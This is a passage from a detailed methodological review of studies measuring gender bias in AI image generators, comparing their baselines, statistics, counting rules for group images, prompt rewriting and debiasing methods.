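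This doesn't always widen the interval. The two courtroom pictures are each 20% female, close to the 22% for the whole batch, so they add people without adding much variation. Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 7 points when pictures are the unit and 10 when people are. Ten pictures are too few for either figure to be reliable, but an audit that resamples people could overstate or understate its uncertainty, depending on how the generator composes groups.

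Sometimes the right unit of analysis is the prompt rather than the picture. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 75 occupational prompts to 13 commercial generators, with one picture per prompt from each. The generators refused ten requests, and Contreras tested the other 965 pictures as independent observations. That is reasonable for a claim about those 75 prompts, but it overstates the evidence for a claim about occupations in general, because a prompt for a typically female job will tend to produce women from most of the generators. If all the generators produced the same gender for each prompt, the 965 pictures would provide no more information about occupations than 75.

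### Equal numbers or the workforce?

Many researchers, including Lyu and colleagues, compare their counts with an even split. This standard needs no outside data, never goes out of date, and suits a prompt such as "a photo of a person". For occupations, though, it counts an accurate reflection of the workforce as biased. Gupta and Brown put women at 87% of American registered nurses, so a generator that matched the profession exactly would be 37 percentage points from an even split.

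Contreras's results show how much the gap depends on what the pictures are compared with. The prompts covered 25 typically male jobs, 25 typically female jobs and 25 neutral ones. The table gives the percentage of pictures that show men and compares it with an even split and with the average male share of the American and global workforces in those jobs.

| Jobs | Pictures showing men | Compared with 50% | Compared with US workforce | Compared with global workforce |
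|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 93.0% | +43.0 points | +11.9 points | +8.5 points |
| Neutral | 68.3% | +18.3 points | +18.5 points | +15.5 points |
| Typically female | 22.5% | −27.5 points | +5.5 points | +2.8 points |

In pictures of typically female jobs, men make up well under half of the people but slightly more than their share of the workforce. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes relative to labour data. The averages support that for typically male jobs but not for typically female ones, where the share of women was slightly lower in the pictures than in the workforce. In all three rows, the share of men was higher in the pictures than in the workforce.

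The workforce figures in that comparison are not very reliable. Contreras asked four language models to look up the statistics and took the median of their answers.

Official statistics are more reliable, but they change. Women were 27% of American chief executives in the comparison that Kay and colleagues published in 2015, 31% in the 2023 data that Gupta and Brown used, and 33.0% in the 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If 30% of a generator's pictures of chief executives showed women, it would overrepresent them compared with the 27% figure but underrepresent them compared with the 33.0% figure. The 2025 averages cover only 11 months because a government shutdown prevented data collection in October.

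The statistics are also incomplete, because the bureau publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations, but only eight of the 11 had a published female share. The paper called a picture stereotype-congruent if it showed the majority gender in that occupation. This test is simple but crude, because it doesn't account for the size of the majority. Women are 53.7% of American financial managers and 79.6% of human resources managers, and a picture of a woman would count as stereotype-congruent in both cases.

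It is also often unclear which country's statistics to use, because most prompts don't name a country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) uses Finnish statistics to sort occupations into five groups, from over 90% women to under 10%, and notes that some jobs would fall into a different group in other countries.

### Which cleaner, and which scientist?

The everyday word in a prompt may not match a single one of a statistical agency's precisely defined categories. Gupta and Brown's prompt "cleaner" could refer to janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women in their data, or to maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% women. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution.

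Figures from other sources could also serve as the comparison. In the bureau's 2025 category for building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, which also covers outdoor work, 2,357,000 of the 5,708,000 workers were women, or 41%. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, or IWPR (2026), reports that women were 83.9% of full-time maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2025.

The four generators Gupta and Brown tested showed women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners. Even the generator at 20% underrepresented women by all of these standards, but the size of the gap depends mostly on what "cleaner" means. For that generator, the gap is 9 percentage points when compared with janitors, 26 with the weighted average and 69 with maids.

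The right comparison for "scientist" is harder to choose. Gupta and Brown used a broad category covering the life, physical and social sciences, which was 48% women in their data and 49% in 2025. Within it, they put women at about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. Women appeared in 1% to 18% of the scientist pictures, depending on the generator. A generator at 18% would be close to the share of women among physicists but 57 points below the share among psychologists.

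Looking at the pictures could help identify the right occupation to compare with. Janitors are the better comparison if the "cleaners" are mopping office corridors, and psychologists are probably the wrong one if the "scientists" are all at laboratory benches.

### Image search

Researchers compare generated images with image search results to test whether a generator is more skewed than the pictures people could already find online. Naik and Nushi took their search baseline from results other researchers published in 2020. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) used the first ten Google results for each occupation, found by searching with the same text given to the generators.

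They found that the gender split in the search results was close to that of the population. Kay and colleagues and the Pew team had found larger differences between the two. The studies used different occupations and numbers of results, and a search engine's ranking can change at any time. Ten results provide very little information about any one occupation, though they may be enough for an average over hundreds of occupations. A search baseline is therefore most useful when researchers collect it at the same time as the generated pictures and use the same labelling method for both.

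### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

If 25% of the engineers in a generator's training pictures were women, we might expect about a quarter of the engineers it generates to be women. If only 10% are, the generator seems to have amplified the imbalance. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated why this happens in two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions came from a public collection called LAION.

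For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned the job and generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as:

abs(generated female percentage − 50) − abs(training female percentage − 50)

In the engineer example, this is 40 − 25, or 15 points. Averaged across all occupations and prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points.

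Seshadri and colleagues then found that almost 60% of the captions specified gender, which the prompts never did. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions specified it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions did not. They were also 10% of the engineers the generator drew from a prompt that didn't mention gender, so it had not amplified the imbalance in images with similar captions.

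Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. Some training captions containing "president" referred to the heads of companies, sports bodies and local associations, while the generator usually drew a national leader. Some captions containing "teacher" referred to guitar and percussion teachers, while the generator drew people in classrooms.

The researchers adjusted for these differences in stages. Leaving out captions that mentioned gender reduced the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. Choosing the captions closest in wording to the prompts reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68. That figure understates the amplification because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05.

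Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike descriptions. After both adjustments, the amplification was still statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. For the prompt "A portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 points to 8.72.

The method also has weaknesses. Seshadri and colleagues labeled only pictures with a single face and at least 90% confidence from CLIP. This filter discarded most of the clear pictures in a later test by Lyu and colleagues. Applying it to both web photographs and generated pictures should cancel some of the error, but only if it affects both in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that were mostly female in one set and mostly male in the other, because the formula cannot handle a reversal. For example, it would count a change from 60% women to 40% as zero amplification. The average could therefore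 be missing some of the largest changes.

Their argument also concerns the cause of the gap, which matters to anyone trying to fix it. Rewriting captions to mention gender as often for male mechanics as for female ones might help. But users type short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten, whether or not the model has exaggerated anything.

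## How large are the gaps when one person is pictured?

The openly available generators in recent audits mostly draw men when a prompt names a job, but some of them mostly draw women when it asks only for "a person". Both the size and the direction of the gap depend on the prompt, so a percentage from one audit can't describe a generator in general.

### Everyday scenes

Girrbach and colleagues cover the widest range of situations. The table gives some of the highest and lowest shares of images showing women that they found, averaged over five open generators and over groups of similar prompts.

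| Prompts | High female shares | Low female shares |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60%, shops 55% | Car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7%, industrial sites 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77%, furniture 64% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
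| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90%, social jobs 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Occupations were the most lopsided category, with most of the 575 prompts producing almost nothing but men. Prompts that placed a person next to an object were the most balanced. Their share of women was most often around 40% and seldom close to 0% or 100%. Places leaned heavily towards men, and even schools, the group with the highest share of women, reached only 68%. The researchers point out that audits that test only occupations measure an extreme case.

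Among household chores, the gaps were smaller indoors than outdoors. Women appeared in 68% of the pictures of laundry, 66% of dishwashing and 62% of bathroom cleaning, but only 5% of outside work on the house. Among the groups of activities involving paid work or money, women were the majority only in teaching, working with animals and writing. They made up 34% of the people doing regular work and 24% of those in a group that included "worrying about money and time".

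These averages depend on how an algorithm grouped the prompts. Mowing had a female share of 3% in the main analysis, but a group labelled "mowing lawn" had 15% when the researchers clustered household chores separately. Another group, about parents and sons, had a female share of 2%, but its prompts included the word "son", so that result is weak evidence of which gender the generators show by default.

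Girrbach and colleagues suspect that generators exaggerate real gender differences in everyday life as well as at work, but they had suitable statistics only for occupations. They checked, for 365 occupations, whether each job's majority gender in the American workforce had an even larger majority in the pictures. It did for 79% to 88% of the 187 mostly male jobs, depending on the generator. For the 178 mostly female jobs, the share was 61% and 63% with the two Flux models, 53% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 41% to 42% with the two smaller Stable Diffusion models.

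The researchers classify every other case as reduced bias, which can be misleading. If women held 90% of the positions in a job and a generator drew them in only 10% of its pictures, that would still count as reduced bias. Generators can also overrepresent women. About 40% of American dentists are women, but three of the five generators drew women in at least 70% of their pictures of dentists.

The prompts that produced more women were much the same across the five generators, especially for activities and occupations. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

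### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models have smaller gaps. They gave 20 occupations, each in five wordings, to four versions of Stable Diffusion and generated 20 pictures per wording with each version, or 8,000 in total. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of them male. Women's average share across the 20 jobs is almost exactly 50% in the workforce figures they used, so the overall gap is about 26 percentage points whether the pictures are compared with the workforce or with an even split.

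Their 95% interval, from 75.1% to 78.7%, is about twice as wide as it should be for 8,000 independent pictures. The standard error is √(0.764 × 0.236 / 8,000), or 0.47 points, which gives an interval of roughly 75.5% to 77.3%. The published interval is also centred on 76.9% instead of 76.4%. Its margin of 1.8 points matches the one they give for a single version's 2,000 pictures, so they may have used the wrong sample size.

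This error doesn't affect the finding that men predominate. The choice of jobs affects the overall percentage much more. The software labelled 57.6% of the people in the ten typically female jobs as men and, judging by the totals, about 95% in the ten typically male ones. With three typically male jobs for every typically female one, the overall percentage labelled as men would have been about 86%.

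Gupta and Brown's claim that every picture contained a face can't rest on DeepFace, because they had turned off its requirement to find one.

The male share was about the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (77.0%) and version 2.1 (77.3%). It rose to 81.0% for SDXL, then fell to 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Almost all of that fall came from the typically female jobs, where the male share dropped from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the typically male jobs, the share calculated from the totals fell only from 96.5% to 95.0%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced far more female teachers and social workers than the earlier versions, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in those versions.

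Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more women overall than version 1.5, but its results for individual jobs were no closer, on average, to an even split. The average distance was 29.1 points, compared with 28.9 for the older model.

Across all 20 jobs, women were underrepresented relative to the workforce by an average of 20 to 31 points, depending on the version. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 46 points, but the upper end comes from the typically female jobs alone.

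Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five jobs. They report that 68.5% of the pictures showed men, which is impossible with exactly 100 pictures, and their figures for the individual jobs average 70%. The four open models averaged about 84% for the same jobs, so GPT-image-1 was probably less skewed, but the test is too small to show by how much.

### DALL-E 3 and rewritten prompts

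One widely used generator showed the opposite pattern. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 pictures per model for each of 30 prompts, most as short as "a Doctor". They used two open models, SDXL and Stable Cascade, and Meta's Emu and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They labelled the roughly 6,000 pictures by hand, so no gender classifier could distort the result.

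SDXL and Stable Cascade drew only men as chief executives and doctors, and only women as nurses. Men were 98% of Emu's chief executives and 88% of its doctors, so Hammad and Sowah's description of Emu as more balanced is true only by comparison. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women were 78% of its chief executives, 82% of its surgeons and 76% of its scientists.

The likely reason is that DALL-E 3's image model never received the prompts as Hammad and Sowah wrote them. OpenAI's interface for developers rewrote each prompt and returned the new version with the picture. In one case, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, with a stethoscope around her neck and her hair in a bun. When the researchers told the system not to modify the prompt, it still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

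Rewriting changes what an audit measures. If the rewriting step specifies a woman for 78% of chief executives, and the image model follows the description, 78% of the pictures will show women even if the image model would draw mostly men on its own. The counts still describe what people get from the product, but OpenAI could change them quickly by adjusting the rewriting instructions, without retraining the image model.

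Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) also report in *BAFIS* that DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts. They say it does this for security reasons, and that the new versions are more detailed, which can improve image quality. They add that it translates German prompts into English. None of this explains why a particular rewrite specifies a woman or a man. Hammad and Sowah suggest that OpenAI overcorrected for earlier bias, which fits their results but is still a guess about the company's motives.

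DALL-E 3's results also vary between studies. Hammad and Sowah cite an earlier study in which 29.7% of DALL-E 3's pictures of medical students or pharmacists showed women. When Weinmann and colleagues used the model through Microsoft Bing in 2025 and asked for a portrait of "a person", 48.4% of the pictures showed women. The prompts, dates and means of access differed, and any of these could change what the rewriting step adds to the prompt.

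Other services may also add hidden information to prompts. Hammad and Sowah used Emu through WhatsApp, on phones they had reset beforehand. When they used a Pakistani number to ask for a picture of a politician, 86% of the pictures included a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, the pictures had Ghanaian flags. Meta hasn't confirmed that it uses such information, but if it does, two researchers in different countries could type the same prompt and end up testing different ones.

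### Five generators and 151 occupations

Klassert and colleagues compared DALL-E 3 with Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground 2.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They generated four pictures for each prompt, 21,140 in all, and used YOLOv8 to find faces and FairFace to label them. The full set includes prompts for groups, so the best evidence about single people comes from prompts for one person, such as "A photo of the face of an accountant".

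With those prompts in English, about 70% of the faces Playground generated were male, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also skewed strongly male. DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev were close to an even split. Over the wider set of prompts, FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men.

DALL-E 3 also had the lowest mean absolute deviation, at 0.195 out of a possible 0.5. If the researchers scored each four-picture batch separately, a balanced generator would average about 0.19 by chance. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score of 0.381 is well above that.

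Klassert and colleagues conclude that no generator reached their "random" baseline, which they built from a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four pictures per prompt, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 25 points, so even a balanced generator would probably have failed the test.

The researchers also compared the pictures with German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, every generator except Playground showed a smaller male share than the German workforce, and they found no general exaggeration. That conflicts with the American comparisons, but the test is rough because the German figures cover broad sectors, and the researchers could match the 151 occupations to them only approximately.

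### A person with no job

In January 2026, Balestri tested two commercial systems with four prompts that did not mention a job. The systems were Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each produced 400 pictures per prompt, or 3,200 in total across both systems. The table gives the percentage that DeepFace labelled female.

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
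|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four prompts | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Almost all of Gemini's pictures showed women, while 70.6% of GPT Image 1.5's showed men. The pooled figure of 61.5% women is therefore not typical of either system.

The GPT figure is an average of very different results. "A human being" produced almost no women, while "someone" produced a clear majority of women. With 400 pictures per prompt, the margin of error is at most five points, so chance can't explain the reversal. Without "someone", men would have made up 85% of the total. If Balestri had tested only "someone", GPT Image 1.5 would have appeared to favour women.

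In both systems, "someone" produced the most women, followed by "a person", "an individual" and "a human being", although Balestri describes the effect of the wording on Gemini as negligible. Girrbach and colleagues saw part of the same pattern in their five open models, where "an individual" leaned towards men and "a person" towards women. Those effects were small, perhaps because their prompts also described an activity, place, object or job, so the word for the person was not the only cue.

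Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for a male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model may have stayed closer to the pictures on the web. The study treats both systems as black boxes, so it can't test either idea or show whether the image models received the four prompts unchanged.

A single adjective can matter just as much. Weinmann and colleagues asked three generators for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person and a competent person. They collected 64 pictures per prompt from each generator and coded gender by hand. SDXL drew women in 87.5% of its pictures of a person and in none of its pictures of a competent person. The share of women fell from 84.4% to 42.2% for Midjourney and from 48.4% to 28.1% for DALL-E 3. Adding "warm" made little difference for any generator.

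SDXL drew men more often than the other three versions that Gupta and Brown tested, but it mostly drew women when the prompt mentioned neither a job nor competence. This suggests that it draws men because of what the prompt implies about the person, rather than because of a general tendency to draw men.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, it is hard to write a neutral prompt because nouns have a gender. For each of five languages (French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), Saeed and colleagues chose 40 words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype. They compared the pictures generated from these words with those from English and Chinese translations.

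Grammatically masculine words raised the share of men in pictures with a clear gender to 73%, from 22% for the English versions. Feminine words raised the share of women to 38%, only three points above the English average of about 35% in the detailed results, although the abstract gives that average as 28%. The increase over Chinese was 18 points.

Some of the masculine effect may come from translation. For example, the researchers translate the masculine German word *Wildfang*, which can mean a wild child of either sex, as "tomboy", which refers to a girl. Such pairs would lower the male share in English for reasons unrelated to grammar. However, the masculine effect was also large for occupations alone, where this problem should be less common.

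DALL-E 3 sometimes showed the opposite effect. Women appeared in 25% of its pictures for grammatically feminine German words, compared with 53% for the English versions. Prompt rewriting could be responsible. If the system translates *die Wache* into "the guard" before drawing, the feminine article disappears and only the stereotype is left. Saeed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Klassert and colleagues concluded that gender bias was stronger in English than in German. In construction and maintenance jobs, for instance, women were 14% of the faces from English prompts and 30% of those from German ones. But the German set also included prompts with explicitly feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin* (female accountant). The researchers left these prompts out of their deviation scores but don't report leaving them out of this comparison.

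If feminine titles made up a quarter of the German prompts and always produced women, the other German prompts would have shown women only 6% of the time in construction and maintenance. German would then look more biased than English. The results for ordinary German job titles, which are grammatically masculine, also suggest this, since more than 80% of the faces that Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated from them were male.

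### Where the audits agree and conflict

| Audit | Generators | Prompts | Pictures | Gender labelled by | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues | Five open models | 3,217 everyday scenes and jobs | 2.29 million kept | InternVL2-8B | Mostly men, especially in jobs |
| Gupta and Brown | Four Stable Diffusion versions | 20 jobs, five wordings | 8,000 | DeepFace | 76.4% men |
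| Hammad and Sowah | SDXL, Stable Cascade, Emu, DALL-E 3 | 30, nearly all jobs | About 6,000 | Hand | DALL-E 3 favoured women in 28 of 30 |
| Klassert and colleagues | Five open and commercial models | 151 jobs, English and German | 21,140 | FairFace | Three leaned male, DALL-E 3 even, FLUX.1-dev leaned female |
| Balestri | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, GPT Image 1.5 | Four words for a person | 3,200 | DeepFace | 93.7% women and 70.6% men |
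| Weinmann and colleagues | SDXL, Midjourney 6.1, DALL-E 3 | Person, warm person, competent person | 576 | Hand | 73.4% women for "person", 23.4% for "competent person" |
| Saeed and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3, Flux 1.1 Pro | 200 gendered words and translations | 28,800 | Three models voting | Masculine grammar raised the male share by 51 points |

The audits' results are most consistent for technical and manual jobs. Open generators drew engineers, builders and mechanics as men nearly every time, whichever method the researchers used to label gender.

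Estimates of the share of men among generated nurses differ sharply. In Gupta and Brown's audit, DeepFace labelled 40% of SDXL's nurses as men, while Hammad and Sowah, labelling by hand, found no men among 50 nurses from the same generator. DeepFace also labelled 42% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's nurses as men, but Girrbach and colleagues found an average of 96% women in nursing jobs across five generators, including that one. Even if the other four drew only women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would have to have drawn at least about 80% women to give that average.

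Differences in the prompts could explain part of this. Gupta and Brown also ran SDXL at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height it was designed for, which may have produced odd-looking faces. But the simplest explanation is that DeepFace labelled many female nurses as men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, it had correctly labelled only about half the women from one generator. In their own check of 50 pictures, Gupta and Brown probably saw only two or three nurses, so they could easily have missed the problem.

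Balestri also used DeepFace, but that kind of error couldn't explain Gemini's results. If DeepFace had labeled some women in Gemini's images as men, the true share of women would be higher than 93.7%.

Results for the Flux models also differ between audits. Girrbach and colleagues found that the models mostly drew workers as men, while Klassert and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev was close to even or leaned female. The lists of jobs probably explain much of this. Girrbach and colleagues used all 575 occupations in the American statistics, which include many separate manual trades, so an average that counts each trade once will include many men. The classifiers and the exact Flux models may also have differed in ways that affected the results.

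Describing a job instead of naming it tends to reduce the gap. For *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, researchers gave Midjourney 67 occupations in two forms, such as "portrait of a doctor" and "someone who helps people in hospital", and generated one picture per prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when it described the job. The person pictured changed from a man to a woman for 13 occupations and from a woman to a man for two.

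Klassert and colleagues found less skewed results for indirect and group prompts than for direct ones in all five generators. The job title itself may cause much of the stereotyping. However, the descriptive example in the Midjourney test also contained the word "someone", and that word greatly increased the share of women in Balestri's pictures from GPT Image 1.5.

There is much less evidence about the newest generators. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney 8. But it studied attractiveness, and most of its prompts specified the person's sex, so its 51,300 faces can't show how often these generators draw women and men by default. Balestri's figures are from January 2026, and Google and OpenAI have both released newer image models since.

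## What changes when a picture holds several people?

Even a prompt for one person can produce a group. Most of Girrbach and colleagues' prompts described a single person, yet at least 43% of the boxes their detector drew must have marked figures beyond the first in an image. Lyu and colleagues asked for "one real person" in every prompt, but their prompt for a cleaner still produced a picture of several people.

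Researchers need a rule for handling pictures of several people, and they have chosen very different ones. The table applies five rules to four invented pictures. In the first picture, one of the men has the largest face.

| Picture | Drop mixed pictures | Label the largest face | Drop if the second-largest box is over half the largest | Average the share within each picture | Count everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
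| One woman and four men, side by side | Dropped | Man | Dropped | 20% women | 1 woman, 4 men |
| A man in front, two women far behind | Dropped | Man | Man | 67% women | 2 women, 1 man |
| Four men, side by side | Man | Man | Dropped | 0% women | 4 men |
| One woman alone | Woman | Woman | Woman | 100% women | 1 woman |
| **Female share** | **50%** | **25%** | **50%** | **47%** | **31%** |

### What each rule hides

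Girrbach and colleagues drop every picture that shows both women and men but keep pictures of groups of one gender. For example, they count a picture of four men but not a picture of four men and a woman.

This rule exaggerates whichever gender is ahead. Suppose a generator chooses each person's gender independently and draws a woman 30% of the time. Among its pictures of two people, 9% show two women, 49% show two men and 42% show one of each. Without the mixed pictures, the female share of images is 9 out of 58, or 16%. For groups of n people and a probability p of drawing a woman, the general formula is:

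female share after dropping mixed pictures = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p at 30%, the share falls to 7% for groups of three and 3% for groups of four. With p at 70%, it rises to 84% for pairs.

Real generators probably do not choose each person's gender independently. If they tend to draw everyone in a group as the same gender, few pictures are mixed and the rule exaggerates the gap less. Pictures of one person also reduce the effect. Girrbach and colleagues do not say how many mixed pictures they dropped, so we can't tell how much the rule added to the gaps they found.

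Balestri labelled only the largest face and so left out everyone in the background. If every picture showed a male doctor with a female nurse behind him, the count would include no women, although half the people were women. The problem is probably small for Balestri's own prompts, such as "a person", but it would be serious for hospital scenes.

Lyu and colleagues drop a picture only if the second-largest box has more than half the area of the largest. A box with half the area is about 71% as tall and 71% as wide, so the software ignores a second person of similar build who stands more than about 1.4 times as far from the camera as the first.

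Lyu and colleagues' hand-made labels have a similar limitation, because the annotators set aside groups with no clear main subject as unusable. The "actual" bias of each generator, against which Lyu and colleagues compared the detectors, therefore also leaves out such groups.

*Bias in Generative AI* instead calculates the percentage of women and men in each picture and then averages the percentages. This keeps the mixed pictures and stops one crowd from dominating the result, but a picture of one woman counts as much as a picture of a room full of men. Counting everyone has the opposite weakness, since a single picture of 30 soldiers could outweigh 20 portraits.

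### A CEO and an assistant

The choice of rule matters most when the prompt asks for more than one person. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people, such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They paired each of 20 stereotypically male jobs, such as sheriff, with each of 20 stereotypically female jobs, such as secretary. Using both left-right orders gave 800 prompts. For comparison, they also generated three pictures of each job on its own.

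Three paid annotators judged whether each person looked masculine or feminine. Wan and Chang also asked BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, for the gender of the worker on the left or right. Its answers showed almost no agreement with the annotators' judgments. FairFace labels each face separately, and its labels agreed well with the annotators' judgments.

Their stereotype score gives each person +1 for matching the stereotype and −1 for not matching it, then averages the results and multiplies by 100. A generator that chose every gender by tossing a coin would score about zero. DALL-E 3 scored 10.00 for single people and 47.38 for pairs. If the annotators could label everyone, the scores convert into these percentages of women:

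| Jobs | Pictured alone | Pictured in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 65% | 25% |
| Stereotypically female | 75% | 73% |
| All jobs | 70% | 49% |

The pairs follow the stereotypes much more closely than the single portraits do, because most of the men have the stereotypically male jobs and most of the women have the other jobs. An audit that only counted the women and men in group pictures would miss this. By that count, the pairs look almost perfectly balanced, while the single portraits look skewed towards women.

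The 65% figure comes from only 60 pictures, so it could easily be off by 12 points or more, but an error of that size is far too small to explain the drop to 25%. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts, which probably produced many of its female chief executives in other audits. This rewriting may work differently when a prompt names two people.

Wan and Chang's best-known result, that over 74% of the pictures showed occupational gender bias, is weaker evidence than the score. They counted biased pictures in two ways, one requiring at least one person to match the stereotype and the other requiring both to match. People in stereotypically female jobs were women 72.5% of the time, so both people can have matched in at most 72.5% of the pictures. The 74% therefore probably includes every picture in which at least one person matched, and choosing each person's gender by coin toss would produce 75% by that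 standard.

A second test compared senior and junior roles, such as a manager and an assistant in the same line of work. The score rose from 4.62 for single people to 18.98 for pairs, a much smaller increase than in the first test. The share of women in the senior roles fell from 64% to 40%. When Wan and Chang added to the prompt that people could hold either role regardless of gender, the score fell to −11.12, meaning the pictures leaned slightly against the stereotype.

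Every occupational prompt pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, so these prompts can't show what happens when someone asks for two engineers.

### Groups with the same job

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, the researchers asked FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for pictures of two, three or four people with the same job. They used 30 jobs, half of them stereotypically male, and five wordings, such as "A group of 3 lawyers" and "3 lawyers standing together". Each generator made ten pictures for every combination of job, wording and group size, or 4,500 in total, before the researchers tried to change its output.

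The paper's "deviation ratio" for gender is the same as the absolute bias score. FLUX.1-Dev scored 0.608, which means about 80% of the labels were for one gender. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.367, or about 68%.

The ratio does not show which gender was in the majority. For FLUX.1-Dev it was almost certainly men, because the stereotypically male jobs were the most lopsided, and the researchers describe its farmers and chief executives as mostly male. The labels for drivers were all one gender, as were those for analysts. For some other jobs, not knowing the majority gender is a problem. Auditors, who are on the stereotypically female list, scored 0.973, which could mean 99% women or 99% men.

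It is also unclear whether these are shares of people or of pictures. According to the paper, the ratio pools every face. But all 60 published gender ratios for individual jobs are multiples of 1/75, the pattern that one label for each of a job's 150 pictures would produce. Pooling the roughly 450 faces requested for each job would allow steps a third that size, and some of the 60 ratios would almost certainly have fallen between multiples of 1/75. The researchers may have used one label per picture, but if so, they do not explain how they chose it.

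A separate score measures diversity within each picture. It is 0 when everyone has the same gender and race, and 1 when the people are as varied as the group's size allows. The average was 0.524 for FLUX.1-Dev and 0.549 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The score can't show how often women and men appeared together, because a picture of a white man and a white woman scores 1, and so does a picture of a white man and a Black man.

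#### Changing one person at a time

The paper mainly tests a way of making groups more varied. Partway through generation, a small program uses the generator's internal signals to predict where each person will appear. It assigns each person a gender and race at random, and for several steps the method nudges only that person's part of the picture towards the assigned gender and race. The generator then finishes the picture as usual.

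The diversity score rose to 0.794 for FLUX.1-Dev and 0.832 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. When 65 human raters compared the new pictures side by side with those from ordinary FLUX.1-Dev or other methods, they usually judged the new ones more diverse in race and gender.

Much of that improvement came from race. The majority gender's share fell only from about 80% to 75% for FLUX.1-Dev and from 68% to 62% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, even though the method assigned women and men with equal probability. For FLUX.1-Dev's chief executives, 99% of the labels were for one gender both before and after. Five of the 30 jobs became less balanced, including lawyers and accountants.

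An older method, Embedding Arithmetic, shifts everyone in a picture in the same direction. With FLUX.1-Dev, it reduced the majority gender's share to 72%, which is closer to even than the person-by-person method's result. But the diversity score fell to 0.285, about half its original level. Pictures of only women can offset pictures of only men, so the total can become more balanced while individual pictures become more uniform.

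### Prompts that add men

The wording of a group prompt can change both the gender mix and the number of people. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, used a language model to write prompts that do not mention gender. As the model wrote, their software tested possible next words on the image generator and favoured those that made one gender more likely. The researchers then removed any prompt that revealed the gender.

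For prompts about several people, the researchers labelled every face they detected. The table combines the shares of men and women among these faces with the average number of faces per picture to show how many men and women appeared in a typical picture.

| Prompts | Men's share | Faces per picture | Men per picture | Women per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61% | 3.17 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
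| Search for prompts that favour men | 78% | 3.75 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Search for prompts that favour women | 51% | 3.14 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The search that favoured men mostly added men rather than removing women. On average, a picture gained one man and lost less than half a woman, which can't be seen from the percentages alone. The search that favoured women barely changed the number of people per picture and ended with about as many women as men.

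In the main single-person test, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the language model's ordinary prompts produced 69% men. The comparison is only weak evidence that groups are more balanced than portraits, because the prompts were different and Plitsis and colleagues do not name the generator they used for groups.

### When the generator draws the wrong number

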